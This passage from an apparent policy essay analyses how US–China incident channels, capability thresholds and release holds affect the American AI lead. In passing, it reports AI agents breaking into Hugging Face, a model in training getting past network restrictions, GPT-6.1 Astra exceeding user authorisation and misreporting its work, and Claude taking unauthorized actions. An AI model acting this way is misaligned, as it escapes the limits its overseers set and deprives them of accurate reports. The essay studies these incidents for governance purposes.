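Such investigators act as trusted intermediaries who examine confidential material and publish the part that others need. This works only if they see enough. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Either period leaves out the messages that agents began exchanging in May. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI for setting extremely restrictive terms and then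 taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The last filter is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading American developers set up in 2023, has a working arrangement of this kind. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability might be a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a threat might be an attempt to break into a model, and a capability of concern is an ability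 that could cause large-scale harm.

Companies would hesitate to publish much of their information about incidents, but they can share it more freely with other members because they know who will receive it. Sharing between members does not itself change the American lead, although that lead could shrink if a member leaks what it receives.

A closed group also leaves out people who need a warning. Neither Hugging Face nor JFrog was among the six companies, so OpenAI had to contact each separately. Chinese laboratories weren't members either, although an accident in one of them could harm Americans. A sensible arrangement would therefore give members and their government the technical detail, affected companies what they need to defend themselves, and everyone else, including foreign laboratories, the general lesson.

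### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments could share warnings in that outer tier through an incident channel. The idea is older than the Hugging Face attack. The two countries held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the delegations didn't match, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials.

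On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The presidents met in Washington a few days later. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a separate channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

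Neither government has publicly defined an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents and said he also expected them to exchange testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China has described its aims more broadly. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), President Xi calls for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China has yet to publish a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. The analysis also cites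 the Hugging Face attack as a reason to keep talking.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Experts who spoke to VOA offered some answers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.
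- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in research from deliberate attacks. She wants news of anything that affects nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

Someone would also have to judge whether an incident meets the threshold. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

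Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), didn't mention the incident channel. It remains unclear whether the channel has opened, and neither government has announced sending an alert.

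If a channel for sharing incident information does open, the United States should lose very little by using it. An alert about an escaped agent might include which systems it is attacking, how to block it, and an assurance that nobody ordered the attack. None of that helps China train a model. The assurance mainly serves the sender, because a government that finds foreign software inside its power grid may otherwise assume the attack is deliberate. Exchanging testing methods needs more care because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, evaluation techniques can also improve a model.

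### If the outsider stays silent

American companies might report their accidents while Chinese ones hide theirs. The Straits Times reports doubts about whether the two countries would use an alert system effectively, given how little they trust each other. Without Chinese reports, the signatories would repeat mistakes that a Chinese laboratory had already made, and an agent that escaped from such a laboratory could reach them before they knew it existed. But their own reports would reveal no more than if Chinese companies reported too, so the lead would stay the same.

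The signatories could also lose reputation. If the public hears only about American accidents, customers abroad may decide that American models are the dangerous ones, and some may buy Chinese models instead. Politicians may react to the reported accidents by restricting the companies that disclosed them. Such restrictions could slow the signatories down, and they are the most plausible way for one-sided disclosure to help foreign competitors gain ground.

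Parties outside the agreement can't keep every accident quiet, because victims can report them. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and an American victim of a Chinese agent could do the same. An accident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside victim to report it, yet it may be more useful to hear about, because there is still time to prevent a harmful version.

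A government that doesn't report an incident may be unaware of it rather than hiding it. Washington couldn't have warned Beijing about the July attack while it was happening, because OpenAI had not yet realised what its agents were doing. Similarly, a Chinese official may have nothing to report if laboratories in China don't monitor their agents closely.

If signatories responded by withholding their own warnings, they would make an accident in China more likely and remain exposed to its effects. They would do better to keep sending general lessons and share technical details only with those who report incidents in return.

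## Capability thresholds

Testing and reporting duties apply to every frontier model. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that creates a duty only when a model reaches it. Until then, a signatory has to do little more than run the tests that show how close its models are. Once a model reaches the threshold, the signatory's burden depends on what it has promised to do, which could be anything from publishing a notice to stopping work for a year.

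OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a Critical model creates new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

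Applying these thresholds takes judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, but an internal safety group then weighs all the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a simpler trigger for mandatory outside testing, the amount of computing power used to train a model. A company knows that figure before training begins and can plan for the testing, whereas it may discover a dangerous ability only partway through training.

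### Four duties, from cheapest to most expensive

A threshold can require a company to report what it found, add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or stop developing it. OpenAI did all four to some extent in August and September 2026 because of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model.

Reporting terms help foreign competitors the least. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Competitors learned that a model this strong was possible, which may have encouraged them, but they did not learn how to train one.

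Safeguards shorten the lead more than testing and reporting do, because the company has to keep running them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Scott Alexander's exchange rate between computing power and lead time gives a rough idea of the effect. If every American laboratory needed 20% more computing power for all its work, a tenfold advantage in computing power would shrink to 8.3 and the lead would shorten by one to two months. If the monitoring covered only a quarter of the work, the loss would be one to two weeks, which is still more than the three to six days he estimated for testing and reporting.

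The loss need not recur with every model, because the overhead can stay at the same percentage. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases should need few new ones. It plans to start building those as soon as a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, which shortens the wait if the model does cross it.

Restricting access mainly reduces sales. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Some security firms would presumably have paid for them, but they had no Chinese equivalent to turn to, because Kimi K3 trailed far behind the top American models in the joint British and American cyber tests. OpenAI's own researchers could still use Astra in their work, so the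 restriction did little to slow the next model. Keeping a whole model from the public for months is a stricter version of the same duty.

A duty to stop development directly shortens the lead over foreign competitors. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Astra might already have reached it. OpenAI could therefore end its own halt by writing the missing standard.

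OpenAI did lose some time. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for the new precautions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. Astra's release began 27 days after the first public warning.

A stop in September gives a cleaner figure, although an incident caused it rather than a threshold. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If every American laboratory had stopped for that long while Chinese ones carried on, a nine-month lead would have fallen to about 8.6 months. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause did hurt the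 company's competitive position. OpenAI probably lost ground mostly to American rivals, which are closer behind and did not have to stop. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* also accepts that the safety reviews it now holds before each stage of a model's life slow its releases.

### OpenAI's rival clause

A company that promises to stop or to add expensive safeguards has to consider what happens if a rival does neither. OpenAI answers this in a section of its framework called "Marginal risk". If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three further conditions apply:

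- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is broadly right, but it leaves out the conditions, including that the rival's safeguards must be weaker than OpenAI's.

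The third condition does little to restrain OpenAI if a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model with no safeguards, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. Most of the restraint then has to come from the first condition, which also becomes weaker, because a guarded product adds less danger once anyone can download a dangerous model with the same ability. OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met.

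The clause is a late remedy for free-riding, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has reached the threshold and caught up in that capability. It could keep OpenAI from falling behind, but it doesn't preserve a lead while OpenAI waits.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. This requirement applied regardless of what anyone else did.

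Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, ended it. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

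For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry should do. The difference between the two is a fair guide to what Anthropic thinks it can't take on alone. One threshold covers a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a new biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, extended to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go much further, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round a model's restrictions or steal its weights. Anthropic says of these wider recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

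An appendix on competitors still contains a duty to delay. The duty covers "highly capable" models, currently defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
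| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near this level has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment directly addresses free-riding. Anthropic can use its lead to work on safety, but it may resume development before the lead is gone. The policy does not define a "significant lead" in months and leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of the same name.

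These conditions protect Anthropic so well that they may rarely be met. American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second commitment does not apply if even one frontier competitor is careless. Tech Trenches similarly criticized a separate pledge Anthropic made in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

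If Anthropic cites rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, arguing that risk across the industry is high but that its own models add relatively little, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a risk report. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

The old promise also had a defect unrelated to foreign competition. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very burdensome protections or even pause. That gave the company a reason not to make the declaration. The same problem affects any agreement in which signatories assess their own models, and it grows as the duty becomes more burdensome. A company has much more reason to argue about where its model stands if crossing a line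 triggers a year's stop than if it triggers only a report.

### What a fixed stop does to a nine-month lead

If an agreement requires developers to stop at a fixed capability threshold, the leaders reach it first and must wait while their competitors catch up. Suppose American laboratories lead by nine months, the agreement makes them stop for twelve, and this does not slow Chinese laboratories. The Chinese laboratories reach the threshold after nine months. If nothing stops them there, they are three months ahead when the Americans start again.

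The result changes if the agreement lets the signatories resume early. The table applies the earlier formula and assumes no loss through disclosure. The second row follows the logic of OpenAI's clause and the third that of Anthropic's, with three months as an example of a "significant lead". The last row assumes that safeguards cause a delay of 1.5 months, the middle of the range for 20% monitoring. As before, s is the share of the delay that outsiders also experience.

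| Duty at the line | New lead in months if s = 0 | New lead in months if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for 12 months, whatever happens | −3 | 3 |
| Stop for 12 months, or until outsiders reach the line | 0 | 3 |
| Stop for 12 months, or until the lead falls to 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| Keep working, with added safeguards | 7.5 | 8.25 |

These early exits work only if the signatories know how far behind the outsiders are. Published estimates of the lead at different times in 2026 range from about four to eight months, and a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model to itself. If the Americans believed they led by nine months but really led by five, a six-month stop meant to leave them three months ahead would put them one month behind. A cautious signatory would therefore restart well before the date its estimate implied.

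OpenAI could also lose more time than the second row shows. Even after its rival had caught up, OpenAI's clause would still require it to have better safeguards than the rival before continuing.

Signatories who wait are most exposed to competitors at the threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model Critical in this category if, for example, it lets the company produce a new generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If an outsider crossed this threshold while the signatories waited, each further month of waiting would set them back by much more than a month. In the twelve-month example, Chinese laboratories would spend three months past the threshold and, at five times their earlier speed, make fifteen months' progress. But OpenAI also fears that this ability could outrun human oversight, so the case for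 stopping is strongest at the same threshold where signatories would lose the most ground by stopping alone.

A capability threshold that triggers only safeguards avoids most of the ground lost to foreign competitors, because the leading developers keep advancing. A capable foreign laboratory or intelligence service outside the agreement could still force every signatory to spend more on security. Anthropic would design its security to withstand the strongest likely attackers outside any credible safety regime, and it writes that developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The extra spending would also make it harder for competitors to catch up by stealing those weights.

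Even a long pause doesn't reduce the American lead in the end if foreign competitors accept the same capability threshold and the same duty to stop there. If American laboratories reach the threshold nine months before Chinese ones, and each must stop for twelve months, the lead disappears for the three months when both are stopped. The Americans then resume in month twelve and the Chinese in month twenty-one, which restores the nine-month lead. This assumes that China complies and that Chinese laboratories don't use the wait to prepare a faster restart.

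In its November post, OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would prefer a law that blocks the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He suggests no levels himself and would leave the choice to a qualified agency. An agency would also prevent companies from deciding for themselves that they had not passed a threshold. But an American law would leave a developer in Hangzhou free to continue while American companies waited for safety to catch up, and that wait would have no fixed end.

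### Thresholds in China

Chinese companies have made safety promises too, but their best-known joint text places little emphasis on capability limits that a model must not exceed. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the text with the commitments that a mostly Western group of companies made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The Chinese commitments went further on data security and open-source models.

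The Seoul signatories also agreed to identify red lines and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese text doesn't focus on red lines. According to Singer, this is because Beijing wanted to show support for AI as a source of growth after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked too restrictive. One Chinese company, Zhipu, had also signed in Seoul.

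China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the cybersecurity standards technical committee TC260, comes closer to the American thresholds in the dangers it covers. The first version, released in September 2024, was neither a law nor a national standard, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Version 2.0 added principles for grading risks a year later, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the many contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba, Huawei and leading research institutes, and thought it might become a basis for later policy.

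Version 3.0 of TC260's framework warns about models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express in September 2026, stresses that all of this is guidance. The framework gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access during training, even if a Chinese laboratory's model shows one of these abilities.

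China's binding rules instead apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Some providers must register the service and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, and after launch providers have duties over content, labelling and user protection. In that respect China already regulates releases more firmly than the United States, where the stopping points in company frameworks are largely voluntary. California and the European Union do impose some duties on frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document on how it meets them, but it treats its own framework as the foundation and says some of its practices go beyond legal requirements.

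A rule that applies only when a company offers a public service leaves two gaps that could let Chinese companies free-ride. A company could train a very capable model and use it only in its own research. It could also publish the model's weights, which Zhao says may not clearly count as providing a public service. Chinese laboratories have released many of their best models this way. If American companies accepted a duty to stop at a given level of cyber ability, Chinese law as Zhao describes it would not clearly require a Beijing laboratory to stop there too.

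Beijing could close these gaps, and there are some signs that it may be starting to. On 1 September 2026 the Chinese cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that get past the controls meant to contain them. Later that month TC260 asked for comments on a guide to developing AI agents securely, although the guide would also be non-binding. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has preferred yearly updates of the framework to new binding law since it issued its rules on generative AI.

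Singer points out that a voluntary industry pledge from the alliance behind the 2024 commitments helped lay the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A similar process could give Chinese laboratories binding thresholds without a treaty. But Zhao expects Beijing to judge American proposals partly by their effect on competition, because Amodei combines his proposals with measures to keep chips from China. China would probably accept a threshold it had written for its own reasons more readily than one that came with export controls.

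## Release timing

A term on release timing delays only the sale of a model, which its developer may be able to run months before anyone can buy it. The term might require signatories to wait a fixed number of days before selling a model, or to keep it off the market until its safeguards are good enough. The United States already has a mild version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, an executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June 2026 asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

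A developer can keep using a model for research while its release is delayed, so the next model need not arrive any later. The delay first reduces the developer's revenue, customer base and influence. It slows capability gains only later, if at all, because the company has less income to spend on chips and fewer users to reveal where the model fails. Internal use matters much more to progress than public release does. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to a company figure repeated by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's next model would probably be set back more if its engineers lost access to the newest model than if customers had to wait for it.

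### Holds on release in 2026

| Model | Inside the company | Limited outside access | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | From February | Selected partners, from April | 9 June, in a guarded version called Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | None reported | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | By November, one of them under restrictions | None reported | No date |

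Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because it found that the model could, on request, discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In April Anthropic began giving the model to cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, could think of only one earlier model that was initially withheld from the public in this way, OpenAI's GPT-2.

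Safety may not have been the only motive. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Putting Mythos on general sale in April would have required chips that were already serving paying customers, so Anthropic couldn't easily have earned some of the revenue it gave up.

Competitors continued to make progress. In April OpenAI was finishing its own cybersecurity product, also for selected partners, and by May outsiders were testing GPT-5.5 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Fable 5 came first on all the main benchmarks at its release, according to The Next Web, and for a short while no rival was selling anything as good. This is compatible with Amodei's remark that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of its lead, since the company was still ahead in June but by less than it would have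 been in February.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before it had finished. But in internal tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, and it gave less accurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*; Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). These faults matter commercially as well as for safety, because a business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to stay within its instructions and report honestly. Some of the delay was therefore ordinary quality control that OpenAI might have needed without any safety commitment.

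Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap between GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation and its replacement at nearly two months. The delay for customers was shorter, between 17 and 47 days depending on the planned release day, because OpenAI had never planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra before October. OpenAI kept refining the underlying model during the wait, although it's unclear how much of that work went into GPT-6.2 Astra.

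OpenAI's customers still got new products. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and on 29 September, a day after the cancellation became public, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having near-Astra intelligence for coding and professional work at a fifth of Astra's standard price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. Among OpenAI's rivals, Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

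Anthropic's latest release pause has no end date. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Some headlines confused this pause with Anthropic's separate six-week delay of training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the two and reports that the release pause covers only some frontier models.

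The pause is too recent for anyone to judge how much it has hurt Anthropic. The company's current models remain on sale, and since Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the pause presumably began after that date or applies to a stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, so both American rivals had a new model to sell when Anthropic announced that it would wait.

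### Where the customers went

Press coverage of the three holds gives no figures for customers who left for an American rival or a Chinese open-weight model, so the available evidence is indirect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, which suggests that investors weren't expecting a mass departure. The rise is weak evidence about the hold itself, though, because Amodei's essay contained several other pieces of news and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

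Some American companies have adopted Chinese models. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, writes that American businesses rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, which can be up to 30 times cheaper, and that a congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own. A customer who wants the cheapest adequate model would probably not have bought Mythos or GPT-6.1 Astra, so this shift would have happened even without a release delay.

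When a release is delayed, the easiest choice for a customer who wants the best model is to keep using the same company's existing one. The next easiest is to switch to another American company's newest model. A Chinese model is usually a bigger step down, though sources disagree on how big. Freedom Bunker cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points, while Artificial Analysis puts the same Kimi model 18 points behind Fable 5.2.

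The national loss from a hold depends on where customers spend their money instead. In an invented example, a two-month hold stops customers from spending $1 billion on a company's new model. They instead spend $600 million on the company's older models, $300 million with American rivals and $100 million on Chinese models, including the cost of running them. The company loses $400 million, but the United States loses only $100 million.

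If an agreement makes every American company wait, customers can no longer move to a newer American model. More of them stay where they are, and some who would have chosen Google choose Moonshot. If the Chinese share doubles, American companies together lose $200 million. Even if they would have spent all of that on a $25 billion training run, it is 0.8% of the cost. Using Scott Alexander's conversion between computing power and time, the loss shortens the American lead by one to three days. If the same customers stayed away for a year, the loss would reach $1.2 billion and shorten the lead by one to two weeks.

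Chinese laboratories wouldn't necessarily collect the money that Americans lose. When customers run an open-weight model on rented computers, much of their spending goes to the computers' owners. The developer gains users and reputation, which may bring in money later.

Anthropic seems to think regular releases matter more than this calculation suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's stock market prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Amodei also argues that a leading company has more power to move the rest of the industry towards good safety practices. A company that holds back its best model may lose some of that influence, although it can also set an example by waiting, which is the aim of Amodei's strategy.

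### A hold in the formula

In the formula from the opening section, a pure release delay has a D of zero, because the leading American laboratory still finishes its best model on time. If the laboratory discloses nothing during the delay, K is also zero. With both at zero, a nine-month lead stays at nine months whether or not Chinese laboratories depend on American ones.

The American lead looks shorter to buyers than it is, because they can compare only released models. If a company holds the best American model for four months before release, as happened with Mythos, and Chinese laboratories publish theirs at once, the nine-month lead looks like five. Measurements that date models from their public release will understate the lead in the same way. Holding models longer could therefore produce headlines about China catching up when no Chinese laboratory had gained ground.

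Withholding a model can even lengthen the real lead, because outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. iPress notes that withholding Mythos might also help prevent such copying. The rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information on how to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

The formula can represent this benefit as a negative K. If each month of delay in seeing American models sets outsiders back half a month, a four-month hold sets them back two months, and the nine-month lead grows to eleven. That figure is optimistic, because outsiders also learn from papers, gossip and departing staff. Access given to partners can also leak. Freedom Bunker says that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

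The protection also ends once the model goes on sale, or once outsiders develop the same ability independently. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model, and four months after Fable 5 went on sale. Fable 5 blocks high-risk cyber requests, so Chinese developers can't easily have copied this ability from its answers. They either got it some other way or developed it themselves.

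Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. If the purpose is to prevent copying, a rule like that loses fewer sales than a general delay, because other customers can still buy the model. But it's easier to evade, since a banned company can buy through another company.

D rises above zero when a company restricts its own staff's use of a new model. Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. If researchers without the new model worked at 80% of their usual speed for a month and a half, D would be 0.3 months, or about nine days. Preparing a model for release can also raise D. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigned researchers from its pretraining team to safeguard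 and security work over the summer, which left them less time to work on the next model.

The formula counts lost sales and lost lessons from users only if they slow research. A few partners can't replace what a company learns from millions of users, because users try things that no tester would think of. Nobody has quantified that loss. The formula entirely omits the habits of foreign buyers and the safety of software that defenders could have repaired sooner.

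### Foreign buyers

China offers other countries models that they can download and keep. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping urged governments to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Hajdari says it has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Once a ministry has built its services around a Chinese model and trained its staff to use it, an American model has to be enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of switching.

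A few weeks' delay is unlikely to decide such a choice, since government purchases take longer than that. Unpredictable access is a greater danger. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited national security without defining the concern. A foreign bank that had started using Fable 5 that week would have learned that Washington could take it away, whereas nobody can take back a model the bank has already downloaded.

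A cable dated 16 July from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" and against European arguments for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. It also told them to present American products as the best tools available. That is harder to argue when the best tools aren't for sale, or when buyers can't tell how long they will stay on sale.

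None of this evidence measures how many foreign customers have chosen Chinese models because an American one was late. The risk is plausible, and it grows with the length of the hold and with uncertainty about when it will end. A fixed limit, such as the 30 days in the executive order, would worry a foreign buyer less than Anthropic's present hold, which lasts until the company is satisfied.

### Defenders who have to wait

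Holding back a model that can attack software also keeps it from people who would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Project Glasswing was meant to avoid this by giving defenders access first. It also helps many people outside the project, because anyone who installs a repair benefits. Partners had about six months to find flaws between April and Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3.

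But a small group of partners can't examine everything. A hospital with its own old software, or a foreign company that makes equipment for power stations, may have flaws that no partner will look for. General release doesn't help them either if the public version refuses dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2, the stronger version it released in November, to vetted organisations. If outsiders soon publish a similar model without safeguards, attackers will get it at the same time as these defenders, who will have had no chance to prepare.

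The remedy is to widen the vetted group as foreign models get closer in capability, although each new partner is another place from which access can leak. Allied governments and the makers of critical software have the best claim to be added first. A release term could name them in advance so that a hold on public sale doesn't also exclude them.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

Apart from any concern about China, some people who worry about safety object to release delays because the public knows less and less about what a company has if it holds a model back but uses it internally. The first accounts of Mythos came mainly from Anthropic and a few partners, and thezvi, who supported the decision to withhold it, acknowledged that he was taking the company's word. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in April that labs' best models might well stop being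 public in the usual way. Freedom Bunker reports that people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI say both now have unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale.

A model can do harm without being released. An internal research model did most of the hacking in the July attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This implies a lower bar for models that only its staff use, although those may be the most capable ones and may run with fewer safeguards. An agreement that only delays release protects the public from misuse by customers but does not reduce the danger from internal models.

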